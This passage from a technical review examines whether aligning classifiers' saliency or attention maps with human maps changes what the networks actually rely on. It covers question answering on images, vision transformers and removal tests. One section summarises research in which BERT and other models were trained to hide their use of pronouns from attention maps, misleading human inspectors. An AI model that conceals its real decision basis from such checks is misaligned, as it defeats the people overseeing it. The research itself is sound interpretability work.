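Direct tests of behaviour did not predict accuracy on shifted data very well either. Three such tests measured whether a network answers correctly from the important boxes alone, becomes uncertain without them, and ignores changes to the other boxes. Ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted data, and adding the three tests did not improve the prediction (0.85). VisFIS did much better than ordinary training on all three tests, but a network that passes them on familiar questions may still fail when the answer frequencies change.

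### Whether the data can measure grounding

HINT and SCR may also have produced weak results because the relevant object is often missing from the network's input. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector had correctly recognised everything relevant for only 26–27% of the GQA test questions. If the detector has mistaken a cow for something else, an alignment loss that points to the cow's box trains the network to rely on wrong information.

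They replaced the detector's usual numbers with encoded words for each object's name and attributes, which let them correct errors in the training data. They also tested separately on questions whose relevant objects the detector had recognised. On such questions with shifted answer frequencies, the accuracies were:

| Training | Uncorrected objects | Corrected objects, boxes chosen by location | Corrected objects, boxes chosen by location and content |
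|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 55.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

The first row has the same figure twice because the choice of boxes only affects the alignment methods. Correcting the objects helped more than any alignment method did, but alignment now helped too, by up to 6.3 points. All three methods did better when the marked boxes had the right content as well as the right location. This comparison partly serves the purpose of a control map, since only the accuracy of the marks changes. There was no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where the annotations are sparser and the questions often require common sense.

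In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz questioned the tests. If a test requires grounding, almost no correct answer should be badly grounded. They checked this by altering objects in the input to see whether the answer depended on the relevant ones. On VQA-CP, UpDn's answers were well grounded for 23.5% of the questions, and about 72% of its correct answers were badly grounded. Two shifted versions of GQA and one of VQA-HAT had the same problem. A network can therefore score higher on any of these tests without better grounding, and better grounding may not raise its score.

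Their alternative, GQA-AUG, changes the object and keeps the question. If the answer to a question is "cat", they rewrite the relevant part of the input so that the correct answer becomes "dog" or "bird", then check whether the model's answer changes to match. Four ordinary networks got only 14–21% of the questions right on the altered inputs, and answers that were correct but badly grounded made up just 4–6% of all answers. A rule-based system that looks up objects explicitly got 81%.

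Training on corrected objects raised the four networks' accuracy on the altered questions to 59–64%. Accuracy on the unaltered originals stayed between 40% and 44%, so an ordinary test would not have shown nearly all of the change. The retrained networks probably did better on the altered questions because those have cleaner inputs. Reich and Schultz did not try HINT, SCR or VisFIS on GQA-AUG, so we don't know whether aligning maps would make a network's answers change with the object.

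## Vision transformers and other networks whose attention is trained on human maps

HINT and most of the other losses discussed so far act on gradients, which describe a calculation the network has already carried out. Attention weights are part of that calculation, so if training moves attention from the sea to the gull, later layers receive more information about the gull and less about the sea. Changing an attention map therefore seems more likely to change the decision than changing a gradient map.

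### How information gets around the attention weights

A vision transformer represents each patch of a picture as a list of numbers, or vector. It also has a summary token, an extra vector from which the last layer reads the label. In each layer, several attention heads update these vectors. A head's output for one token is a weighted average:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The attention weights *a_i* are nonnegative and add up to 1. The head computes a value *v_i* from the vector of patch *i*, and this value is what the patch passes on. If *a_i* is zero, the patch contributes nothing to the weighted sum of values.

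An attention map shows the weights but not the values. Suppose the toy bird classifier gives the gull a weight of 1/3 and the water 2/3, with values of 3*b* and 3*w*, so its score is *b* + 2*w*. After retraining, the weights could be 0.99 and 0.01, and the values about 1.01*b* and 200*w*. The attention map would then lie almost entirely on the gull, but the score would still be *b* + 2*w*, so the network would make the same mistakes. Its input gradient would still put two thirds of the importance on the water.

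Information about the water can also take other routes. Earlier layers mix information between patches, so the vector at the gull's position may already include information about the water when a later layer attends to that position. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), a study of language models, found that information from different words mixes heavily in this way. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so whatever a token picked up earlier can bypass the attention step. An average over heads can also hide one head that attends to the water.

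The same study proves that attention weights are not unique when there are more tokens than numbers in a head's vectors. The transformer ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and 64 numbers per head, so its output would be exactly the same under many different sets of weights. A follow-up, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), adds that the network computes its weights from other vectors, called keys, whose size strongly affects whether the weights are unique in practice.

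### Text models that use words they barely attend to

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that training can find such routes. They chose text tasks that a network cannot solve well without certain words. One was to tell whether a biography described a man or a woman, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. Another was to judge a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. They then penalised attention to the pronouns or the review:

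$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda \log(1 - A)$$

Here *A* is the share of attention on the chosen words. Someone who sincerely wanted a network to ignore these words could use the same loss. The results with λ = 1 were:

| Network and chosen words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy (attention) | With the penalty: accuracy (attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (BERT), pronouns | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (below 0.001%) |
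| Transformer (BERT), review | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.6% (below 0.001%) |
| Recurrent network, pronouns | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (below 0.000001%) |
| Simple network, pronouns | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| Simple network, review | 48.9% | 70.7% (48.4%) | 48.4% (8.7%) |

In the first four rows, attention to the chosen words almost disappeared while accuracy stayed far above what is possible without them, so these networks must still have used the words. In the last row, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the penalty apparently stopped that network from using the review. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it was too small a network to satisfy both parts of the loss.

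To find how information from the pronouns was reaching each network's output, the researchers set the remaining attention to the pronouns to zero. The recurrent network, which passes information between words before it applies attention, still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. The simple network, which attends directly to the word vectors, fell to about 50%. It had been using the 0.8% of attention left on the pronouns, and had enlarged their vectors to make up for the small weight, much like the toy classifier with its value of 200*w*.

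These maps also misled people. Three graduate students examined attention maps from an ordinary network and a retrained one, both of which used gender to help tell surgeons from other physicians. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the retrained network's.

### An attention module trained on ClickMe maps

In vision, *Learning what and where to attend*, the 2018 paper that introduced ClickMe, also describes an attention module trained on the game's maps. The researchers added the module to six layers of a ResNet-50. It computes a mask with values between −1 and 1 and multiplies the layer's activity by it. Their loss is

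$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{R^l}{\|R^l\|_2} - \frac{A^l}{\|A^l\|_2} \right\|_2$$

where *R^l* is the click map, resized to fit layer *l*, and *A^l* is the overall size of the mask at each position. The loss leaves the network considerable freedom. A mask value of −1 counts the same as +1, although it reverses the activity, and nothing determines which features the mask should let through. A residual connection also carries the layer's input around the module.

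The researchers trained one set of networks only on pictures with click maps and another on all of ImageNet, where about 16% of the pictures had maps:

| Network | Accuracy, ClickMe pictures only | Match with ClickMe maps | Accuracy, all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.3% | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| With module, no human maps | 46.1% | 64.2% | 72.7% |
| With module, boxes around the clicks | 41.9% | 76.4% | 72.8% |
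| With module, ClickMe maps | 50.7% | 88.6% | 73.8% |

The boxes are a useful control because they mark roughly the same place as the clicks but without the detail. On the smaller dataset, training on boxes made the maps more human-like but reduced the network's accuracy. Training on click maps improved both similarity to human maps and accuracy, so the gain did not come just from teaching the module to attend to the object's location. A module trained on shuffled click maps would have been a stricter control.

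However, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures does not show which parts of the pictures the networks needed. The researchers gradually revealed pictures to people in the order of the click maps, but did not run this test on the networks. Participants reached their best accuracy when they saw 40% of the clicked parts, or 6% of all pixels. With maps from SALICON, a dataset that records where people look when they have no task, participants reached that accuracy only once the whole picture was visible.

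In *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built a transformer for mammograms that starts with the 49 of 196 patches that a radiologist looked at most. They deliberately added a residual connection that restores all the patches, including the background, before the last layer. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 92.8%, while masks based on a network's own Grad-CAM maps gave no improvement. But the percentages correspond to a test set of 83 pictures, so the gain amounts to eight pictures. To judge whether the network had stopped using shortcuts, Ma and colleagues inspected its Grad-CAM maps and counted 264 of 410 cases as improved. Altering the background would have tested this directly, since the last layer still receives it.

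### A transformer trained on human fixations

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, published in April 2026, Ethan Knights fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on SALICON maps for 10,000 photographs. SALICON estimates eye fixations from mouse movements. The trained map was attention rollout, which averages the heads in each layer, allows for residual connections, and multiplies the layers together to estimate how much of each patch reaches the summary token. It does not take the values into account. The loss was

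$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(c,\, c_0) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}$$

with λ = 1. The first term is the mean squared difference between the summary token's final vector *c* and the same vector *c*₀ in the original network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, here the rollout map and the human map.

Knights trained only the attention layers, about 33% of the network's parameters, and describes this as separating the choice of location from the network's knowledge. But that 33% includes all the matrices in these layers, even those that compute the values, so training could change what each patch passes on as well as where the network attends.

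The first term matters more for our question. The layer that reads the summary token's final vector stayed frozen, so the label depends only on that vector. Training therefore pushes the network to give the same answers as before while its map changes. Anders and colleagues used almost the same method to put the number 42 into saliency maps. The goal here was different, but this loss favors unchanged accuracy whether or not the network's strategy changes.

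For the control, Knights trained a second copy of the network on the same human maps shuffled between pictures. Five scores compared each network's rollout map with the human map on 5,000 other photographs:

- the correlation between the two maps
- the network's average attention at the fixated points
- how well its map separates fixated from other pixels
- the overlap between the two maps
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence

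The network trained on matching maps did better than both the original and the shuffled control on all five, and its correlation improved for every photograph. The content of the human maps therefore affected the network's map.

Two further measures compare how strongly the maps favour living things and small objects. The numbers are differences in attention density:

| | People | Original network | Shuffled maps | Matching maps |
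|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living minus non-living | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small minus large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |

Shuffled maps alone produced half of the shift towards living things and about two fifths of the shift towards small objects. Knights argues that the reversal for small objects points to a real change in the network's representations, since the loss has no term for object size. But the human maps are biased towards small objects, so a network that learns to imitate them should show the same bias in its own map, which is where the reversal appears.

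Accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet, on distorted ImageNet pictures, or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that varies objects' backgrounds and viewpoints. The data favoured "no difference" over a difference by factors of 222, 243 and 89. These accuracy tests were the only tests of the network's answers. Knights did not hide or reveal the fixated regions, so the study tested agreement with human fixations, not reliance on the fixated regions. If the network had stopped relying on typical backgrounds, its accuracy on ObjectNet might have improved.

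Rollout is also a poor guide to what a transformer uses. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared four kinds of map by removing patches from most to least important, and then in the reverse order. The score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, and higher is better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and the other three scored between 0.34 and 0.38. On photographs with objects of two classes, rollout scored 0.15 and the others scored at least 0.40. This makes it easier for a network's rollout map to change without its decisions changing.

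A similar procedure failed on a ResNet-50. When its Grad-CAM maps were trained to match human maps, their correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights takes this as a sign that transformers are especially suited to this kind of training. However, the type of map, the trained layers and the weight of the alignment term all differed between the two experiments, and the harmonizer aligned a ResNet-50 without such a loss of accuracy.

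### Relevance maps and a looser constraint

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, left their networks freer to change. Their map multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, so only attention that raises the score counts. They fine-tuned seven transformers to make these maps match outlines of the objects in 1,500 ImageNet photographs. To protect accuracy, they rewarded confidence in whichever label the network predicted, without tying the summary token to its old value.

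Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet but rose by 5.0 points on ObjectNet and 5.8 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong. One network stopped classifying a lemon on grass as a golf ball. These changes in the answers are what we would expect if the networks relied less on the background.

It is less clear how much of this came from the outlines. Chefer and colleagues report no training runs with misplaced outlines or with the confidence term alone. Without the term that penalises relevance on the background, ViT-B still improved from 35.1% to 39.7% on ObjectNet, compared with 42.2% with the full loss. Another network, DeiT-B, improved only from 31.4% to 33.0% without this term, compared with 35.9% with the full loss.

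### CAMAL and removal in the network's own order

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, a paper from May 2026, also speak of aligning attention, but by "attention" they mean a Grad-CAM map, even in transformers. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha)$$

where α is the map's average value inside a mask of the object and β its average outside. They trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound images, pets and flowers, and compared them with ordinary networks and with networks guided to regions that CLIP had highlighted. Averaging their accuracies over all 18 combinations gives the last column:

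| Training | Map overlap with the mask, ResNet on pets | Map overlap with the mask, ViT on pets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.8% | 7.9% | 85.6% |
| Regions from CLIP | 2.5% | 3.2% | 87.5% |
| Object masks (CAMAL) | 67.2% | 79.9% | 88.8% |

The CLIP regions were often fragmented or in the wrong place, and the maps of networks trained on them overlapped with the pets even less than those of ordinary networks. Yet these networks got more than half of the accuracy gain, so most of the improvement did not require a map that lies on the object. Hundal and colleagues likewise conclude that the main benefit is better maps. In networks that play the video game Doom, the overlap also rose, but the scores did not reliably improve.

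They then removed and inserted pixels in the order given by each network's own map, as Petsiuk and colleagues had done, and tracked the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 13.6% lower for removal and 6.4% higher for insertion than with ordinary networks, and 39% lower for removal and 35.3% higher for insertion than with the CLIP-guided networks. A general change in confidence cannot easily explain these differences, because it would tend to move both areas in the same direction.

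The result supports the claim that CAMAL's maps are more faithful. It is also evidence against the kind of deception that Heo and colleagues produced, where removing pixels in the altered map's order did less damage than removing them at random. Since CAMAL's maps mostly highlight the object, the steep fall suggests that its networks depend on the object.

But the ordinary networks may have relied on the object just as much. Their maps covered little of it, so the test removed different pixels from their pictures. A steeper curve can come from a map that better shows how a network decides, even if the network still decides the same way. Hundal and colleagues had an object mask for every picture, so they could have hidden the same object from both kinds of network and compared how far each one's confidence fell.

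## A 2026 comparison of aligning maps with training on altered images

In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues published a comparison of two ways to use object masks in training. They trained some networks with losses on the saliency map and others on altered copies of the pictures. Both methods used the same masks, so the comparison tests the effect of how the masks are used. Because the researchers had built the pictures themselves, they could show every network the object alone or the shortcut alone.

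### Clothes with three planted shortcuts

Each picture shows an item from FashionMNIST, such as a shirt or a sandal, pasted at a random place on a small CIFAR-10 photograph. The network has to classify the item as one of ten kinds. The shortcut is a coloured square in the top left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole picture. In training, the shortcut matches the item with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. At 0.95, a network that used only the square could get 95% of the training pictures right, but only 10% once the squares are random.

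Dembinsky and colleagues used 20,000 training pictures for each version and two networks, a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They added one of four objectives to the usual task loss, all adapted from *VisFIS*, the earlier work on questions about pictures:

| Objective | Loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x_e),\,y)$ | The right label when only the item is visible |
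| Uncertainty | $\mathrm{KL}(f(x_u),\,\text{uniform})$ | Equal probabilities when the item is hidden |
| Invariance | $\lVert M \odot (1-T)\rVert_1$ | No importance outside the item |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(M,\,T)$ | A map shaped like the item |

Here *x_e* is the item on a plain background, *x_u* is the picture with a disc covering the item, and *T* is the item's mask. *M* is the input gradient, made positive and rescaled so that only its distribution over the picture matters. The first two versions trained on altered pictures, and a fifth combined all four.

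### Behaviour and maps moved separately

The first measure was accuracy on complete pictures with random shortcuts. The sufficiency objective improved accuracy most clearly, especially for the squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the item. Average gains from training on altered pictures reached 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for the two losses on maps. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. No objective made much difference where the shortcut was weak or absent, since there was little to correct.

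These gains are somewhat optimistic because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight λ for each objective by its accuracy on the same random-shortcut pictures they used to measure the gain. The map losses gained little even though their weights were chosen the same way.

To measure reliance directly, the researchers subtracted a network's accuracy on the shortcut alone from its accuracy on the item alone. Sufficiency again gave the most consistent improvement for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. However, the networks in that condition had been trained on the same kind of picture that this test uses, an item on a plain background. A network could learn to recognise items on plain backgrounds and still use the square whenever one is present. The higher accuracy on complete pictures is therefore better evidence that the strategy changed.

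The order was reversed for plausibility. Invariance and Alignment raised the share of the map inside the item's mask by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency had a smaller effect. The improvement was clearest in the input gradient and two related maps. It was weaker and less consistent in maps from occlusion and two other methods that hide parts of the picture, which suggests that training changed the gradients more than the networks' response to hidden regions.

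### Why altered pictures have a more direct effect

Suppose the toy bird classifier's score is *S* = *ab* + *cw*, and bird and background match in every training picture. The ordinary task loss then depends only on the sum *a* + *c*, so it pushes both weights up equally. Sufficiency adds a loss on pictures with the background removed. In those pictures *w* is zero, so the added loss depends only on *a* and pushes it up further. If both weights start at zero, *a* stays larger than *c*, and the classifier follows the bird whenever the two cues disagree.

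A real network may learn to rely on the water much faster than on the bird, so the extra push may not be enough. But that push acts on the network's answers, while a map loss acts only on slopes, which a network can flatten and still rely on the water.

Sufficiency loses this advantage when the shortcut lies on the object. A colour cast tints the object as well as the background, so removing the background leaves part of the shortcut in place. Sufficiency's gains were weaker and less systematic for colour casts, and the map losses came closer to matching them.

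This may also explain why the order was different in *VisFIS*. On its computer-generated scenes, alignment alone raised accuracy on shifted data by 4.8 points, and sufficiency alone raised it by 4.1. The shortcut there was in the question, which doesn't change when boxes are hidden.

The map losses may have had a weak effect partly because of how Dembinsky and colleagues set them up. They rescaled the maps, so the losses never required small gradients. The penalty that Ross and colleagues used on decoy digits did require them, and it probably worked partly because of the smoothing this causes. The weights were also low. The Invariance loss ranged from about the size of the task loss to a hundredth of it, and λ never exceeded 1, whereas Ross and colleagues recommended making the two terms roughly equal. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that small weights already moved the maps and larger ones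 added little, but we can't tell from this whether larger weights would have changed the answers.

The comparison also included no network trained towards random or misplaced masks, so it is unclear how much the masks' content contributed to the small gains. The images are simple and artificial, and their shortcuts are much more clear-cut than those in hospital images.

### When the fidelity score falls

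The fourth measure was fidelity, another word for faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in 20 equal steps, once from most to least important according to the map and once in the reverse order. Their score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \Big(\frac{21-i}{20}\Big)^{3}\,\big(L_i - M_i\big)$$

where *M_i* is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after *i* steps with the most important pixels first, and 0 otherwise. *L_i* is the same for the reverse order. The first factor makes early steps count most. It is 1 for the first step and about 0.17 for the tenth.

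For ResNet18, the score often fell when the network improved. When backgrounds were strongly predictive, Sufficiency raised accuracy and reliance on the item, but the score fell for all six kinds of map. With the strongest squares, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but the score fell again. The transformer's scores rose more often, partly because several started lower.

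Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that, in the case with the squares, training changed the map more than it changed the network's behaviour. The ordinary network relied on the square and its map highlighted it, so the map was faithful. The retrained network's map highlights the item, but the network may still respond to the square. The test pictures had the same shortcut as the training pictures, so the network could still give the same answer when the item was removed and the square remained.

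The score can also fall without any mismatch, because it is higher for networks that rely on something small. If a network uses only the square, which covers less than 5% of the picture, a perfect map puts the square first. The answer then changes at the first step, and the score is about 5.5, the highest possible. If another network uses only the item, its answer might not change until the third step, when enough of the item is gone. Its score would then be only about 3.7, even though its map is also perfect. A network that switches from the square to the item could therefore get a lower score even if its map stayed faithful.

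The replacement pixels might matter too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites evidence that filling removed pixels with a fixed value can distort such scores. Dembinsky and colleagues found much the same pattern when they added random noise instead of using an average colour, so the choice of colour is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although noisy images are unnatural too.

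### Altered photographs

Maps and behaviour had already come apart in a comparison on photographs by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*. They made two altered copies of each training picture. One kept the object, replaced the background and kept the label. The other removed the object and filled the hole, for example with scenery from a generative model, and the loss penalised the original label:

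$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = -\log\big(1 - P(y \mid x_{\text{without object}})\big)$$

These are their results on Waterbirds. The map score measures how well a saliency map picks out the bird's pixels in the mismatched pictures, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Training | Map score | Accuracy, matching backgrounds | Accuracy, mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 98.4% | 76.1% |
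| Gradient penalty, moderate | 55.0 | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| Gradient penalty, strong | 57.7 | 97.6% | 72.4% |
| Background replaced by noise | 50.6 | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Bird removed | 48.4 | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both alterations and penalty | 50.2 | 94.8% | 90.6% |

The network with the best maps was the least accurate on mismatched backgrounds. Training on images with the bird removed raised that accuracy by 9.5 points but left the map score almost unchanged, so anyone who judged these networks by their maps would have missed the improvement.

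Some of this gain may be specific to two-class tasks. If a picture of the sea is "not a waterbird", it must be a landbird, so the altered pictures train the network directly against the shortcut and might even teach it a weak form of the opposite shortcut. The lower accuracy on matching backgrounds is consistent with this. On a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs, the same alteration raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds only from 47.5% to 50.0%. Training towards equal probabilities, as in the Uncertainty objective, also worked poorly for Chang and colleagues.

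Training on altered pictures did not always work better than a gradient penalty. Chang and colleagues also trained networks to recognise animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and tested them at new locations. The penalty raised the AUC from 70.2% to 72.2%, while the best single alteration raised it to 71.9%. Combining the penalty with pictures in which the animals had been tiled over raised it to 74.0%, but results varied by a point or more between runs.

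*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) likewise found the two approaches complementary, on more than a million ImageNet photographs. With noise added to the surroundings, an ordinary network labelled 52.0% of images correctly, one trained with a gradient penalty 54.4%, one trained on such noise 59.2%, and one trained with both 63.9%. The test favored the networks trained on noise because they had already seen similar images, but adding the penalty to noise training still raised accuracy by nearly 5 points.

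A network can learn to treat plain, scrambled or noisy backgrounds differently from real ones, so it may still rely on the real ones. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, use real backgrounds instead. They roughly label the bird in 287 pictures, train a small network to find it in the rest, fill the holes left by cutting the birds out, and paste each bird onto backgrounds from other pictures.

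They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture had a background that matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training, 79.1% with the method from Chang and colleagues and about 92% with swapped backgrounds. None of the three used a loss on a saliency map. But Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so swapping produces training pictures much like the mismatched test pictures. Chang and colleagues left a similar method out of their ImageNet comparison for this reason. A fairer test used pictures in which an image generator had produced the dog and the background together. Swapping backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 50.7% to 78.0% at the middle of three difficulty levels, which had two backgrounds per breed.

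The masks can be coarse, provided they cover the whole object. Worst-group accuracy hardly fell when Roder and Schweighofer labelled too much of the image as bird, but it fell sharply when they labelled too little. A mask that is too small leaves pieces of the bird in the background, and the method then pastes those pieces behind birds of the other class. How they filled the holes left by removing the birds mattered much less. Even using the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 points compared with using a generative model.

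### SAGE and human maps applied through blurring

Crum and Czajka (2025), in *SAGE*, use human importance maps to decide where to blur a picture. For each training picture *x*, they make one copy that stays sharp only where people marked it as important, one that is blurred only there, and one that is blurred everywhere. One part of their loss asks for similar outputs from the original and the copy with sharp important regions, and for similar outputs from the other two. The second part compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network passes to its last layer:

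$$\max\big\{\, d(z, z_{\text{keep}}) - d(z, z_{\text{blur}}) + d(z, z_{\text{all}}),\; 0 \,\big\}$$

*d* is one minus the cosine similarity, *z* is the embedding of the original, and the other three are the embeddings of the copies with sharp important regions, with blurred important regions and with everything blurred. The term is zero only if blurring the important regions moves the embedding at least as far as the sum of the shifts from blurring the whole picture and from blurring the rest. A second term does the same in reverse, starting from the fully blurred copy. The loss does not include any saliency map of the network.

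Crum and Czajka tested the method on detecting fake irises, computer-generated faces and abnormal chest X-rays. They also ran the control that Dembinsky and colleagues left out, by reversing the human maps so that they marked the unimportant regions. The table shows the AUC for a ResNet50, with CYBORG, a loss that aligns the network's own map with the human one, for comparison:

| Training | Irises | Faces | Chest X-rays |
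|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.878 | 0.487 | 0.832 |
| CYBORG, human maps | 0.886 | 0.531 | 0.840 |
| CYBORG, reversed maps | 0.888 | 0.525 | 0.836 |
| SAGE, human maps | 0.945 | 0.587 | 0.850 |
| SAGE, reversed maps | 0.906 | 0.577 | 0.836 |

Reversing the maps made practically no difference for CYBORG. For SAGE, the content of the maps does seem to matter on irises, where reversing them lowered the score by 0.039, but reversed maps still kept about two fifths of the gain over ordinary training. On faces, they kept about nine tenths of the gain, and scores varied between runs by far more than the difference between correct and reversed maps.

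Training on altered images did not always help either. An older method that trains on images with the unimportant regions blurred scored 0.834, 0.464 and 0.803, below ordinary training on all three tasks.

Crum and Czajka did not plant a shortcut or measure what their networks relied on, so the higher scores do not show that a shortcut lost its influence. Their blur averages over only 7-by-7-pixel squares, which removes fine texture but leaves brightness, tint and large patches of colour almost intact. A network that recognised waterbirds by a broad expanse of blue would produce nearly the same outputs and embeddings for all four versions of a picture. Every term SAGE adds to the task loss would then be close to zero and would do little to discourage the shortcut.

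## Which removal tests separate a changed strategy from a changed map

Removal tests could show what SAGE's networks relied on, but some of these tests can make two very different networks look the same.

### Two networks with the same map

In this invented example, two networks sort waterbirds from landbirds. Network A scores a picture by *S* = *b* and ignores the background. Network B uses *S* = *b* + 2*s*(*w*), the toy classifier whose response to the background is flat at every real background. Both input gradients lie entirely on the bird. Say that A and B each read any cue they use correctly in 95% of pictures. Their accuracies are then:

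| Network | Intact, matching background | Bird hidden | Background hidden | Background swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *b* | 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| B: *b* + 2*s*(*w*) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The first and third columns do not distinguish the networks. B does well with the background hidden because it falls back on the bird when no other cue conflicts with it.

The second column separates A from B here, but it is less dependable than the fourth. If A also used the background as a weak second cue, with *S* = 2*b* + *s*(*w*), its map would stay the same and the bird would still decide every answer when visible. But with the bird hidden, A would follow the background and score 95%, just like B. Hiding one cue shows only whether the other is enough by itself, whereas swapping shows which cue the model follows when they disagree.

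No column shows whether the human content of the maps mattered, so we also need an ordinary network and one trained on control maps for comparison. If only the map changed, the answers match the ordinary network's in every test. The other two outcomes are harder to separate:

| Test | Human maps moved reliance to the object | A general effect, which control maps also produce |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding regions in human order | Accuracy falls faster | Accuracy may fall more slowly, if the network tolerates damage better |
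| Revealing only those regions | Accuracy rises faster | Accuracy may also rise faster |
| Noise on the object or its surroundings | Noise on the object does relatively more harm | Both kinds of noise may do less harm |
| Swapping backgrounds | A wrong background costs less | A wrong background may also cost less |
| Editing the object out | Confidence in the old label falls further | Confidence may move either way |
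| Comparing errors with people's | Errors become more human-like | Errors may also become more human-like |

### What a map can imply about behaviour

Pairs like A and B exist for more elaborate maps too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if a picture's importance scores add up to the difference between the network's output for that picture and its average output on a baseline, such as a black picture. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

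Suppose a network adds a term *t*(*u*) to its score, where *u* is the brightness of the background, and *t* is 0 at *u* = 0 and *u* = 1 but −3 at *u* = 0.8. For a picture with *u* = 1 and a black baseline, every complete and linear method gives the background an importance of *t*(1) − *t*(0) = 0. The background gets the same importance in a network that ignores it. But darkening the background from *u* = 1 to *u* = 0.8 lowers only the first network's score, by 3.

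The main theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses only the map to decide between two hypotheses about a network's behaviour near a picture, such as "it ignores this feature" and "it reacts to this feature". The specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all networks that fit the first hypothesis, and the sensitivity is the same for the second. If the networks can be reasonably flexible, then

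$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves equality, so the map is not guaranteed to do better. This result covers the worst case, and networks trained on real data might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on three image datasets. They changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether five kinds of map could predict the effect. All five did about as well as guessing. But changing a single pixel rarely matters much, so this experiment is weak evidence about larger regions.

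The theorem does not cover the plain input gradient, which many alignment losses use. The gradient shows whether a network reacts to a sufficiently small change, but replacing the sea with a forest is a large one. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for much simpler functions and shows that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem, which gives some support for testing whole regions.

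Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the network directly. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would have an over 90% chance of detecting a network that reacts to it and would never raise a false alarm, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input. A removal test also queries the network, but with far fewer pictures, so the choice of pictures matters a lot.

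### Hiding and revealing regions

The main problem with both hiding regions in the order of a human map and revealing only those regions is that networks are rarely trained on such images. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from the mask itself rather than the missing feature.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how serious this is by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet pictures. With half the patches black, a ResNet-50 often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which fit the black squares better than the original picture. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the old ones.

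LIME estimates the importance of image regions by switching them on and off. Blacking out the top-ranked patches changed the ResNet's answers at about the same rate whether the ranking came from LIME applied to that network, LIME applied to another network or chance. A removal test is of little use if it gives similar results for a network's own map and a random one.

In a study of alignment, this bias can hide a real difference in strategy between the two networks, because black squares may ruin both networks' predictions and make their curves look alike. It can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist, if alignment training happens to make one network more tolerant of black squares. The pixel-removal comparison on the fooled DenseNet121 probably avoided the first problem, since different removal orders gave clearly different curves.

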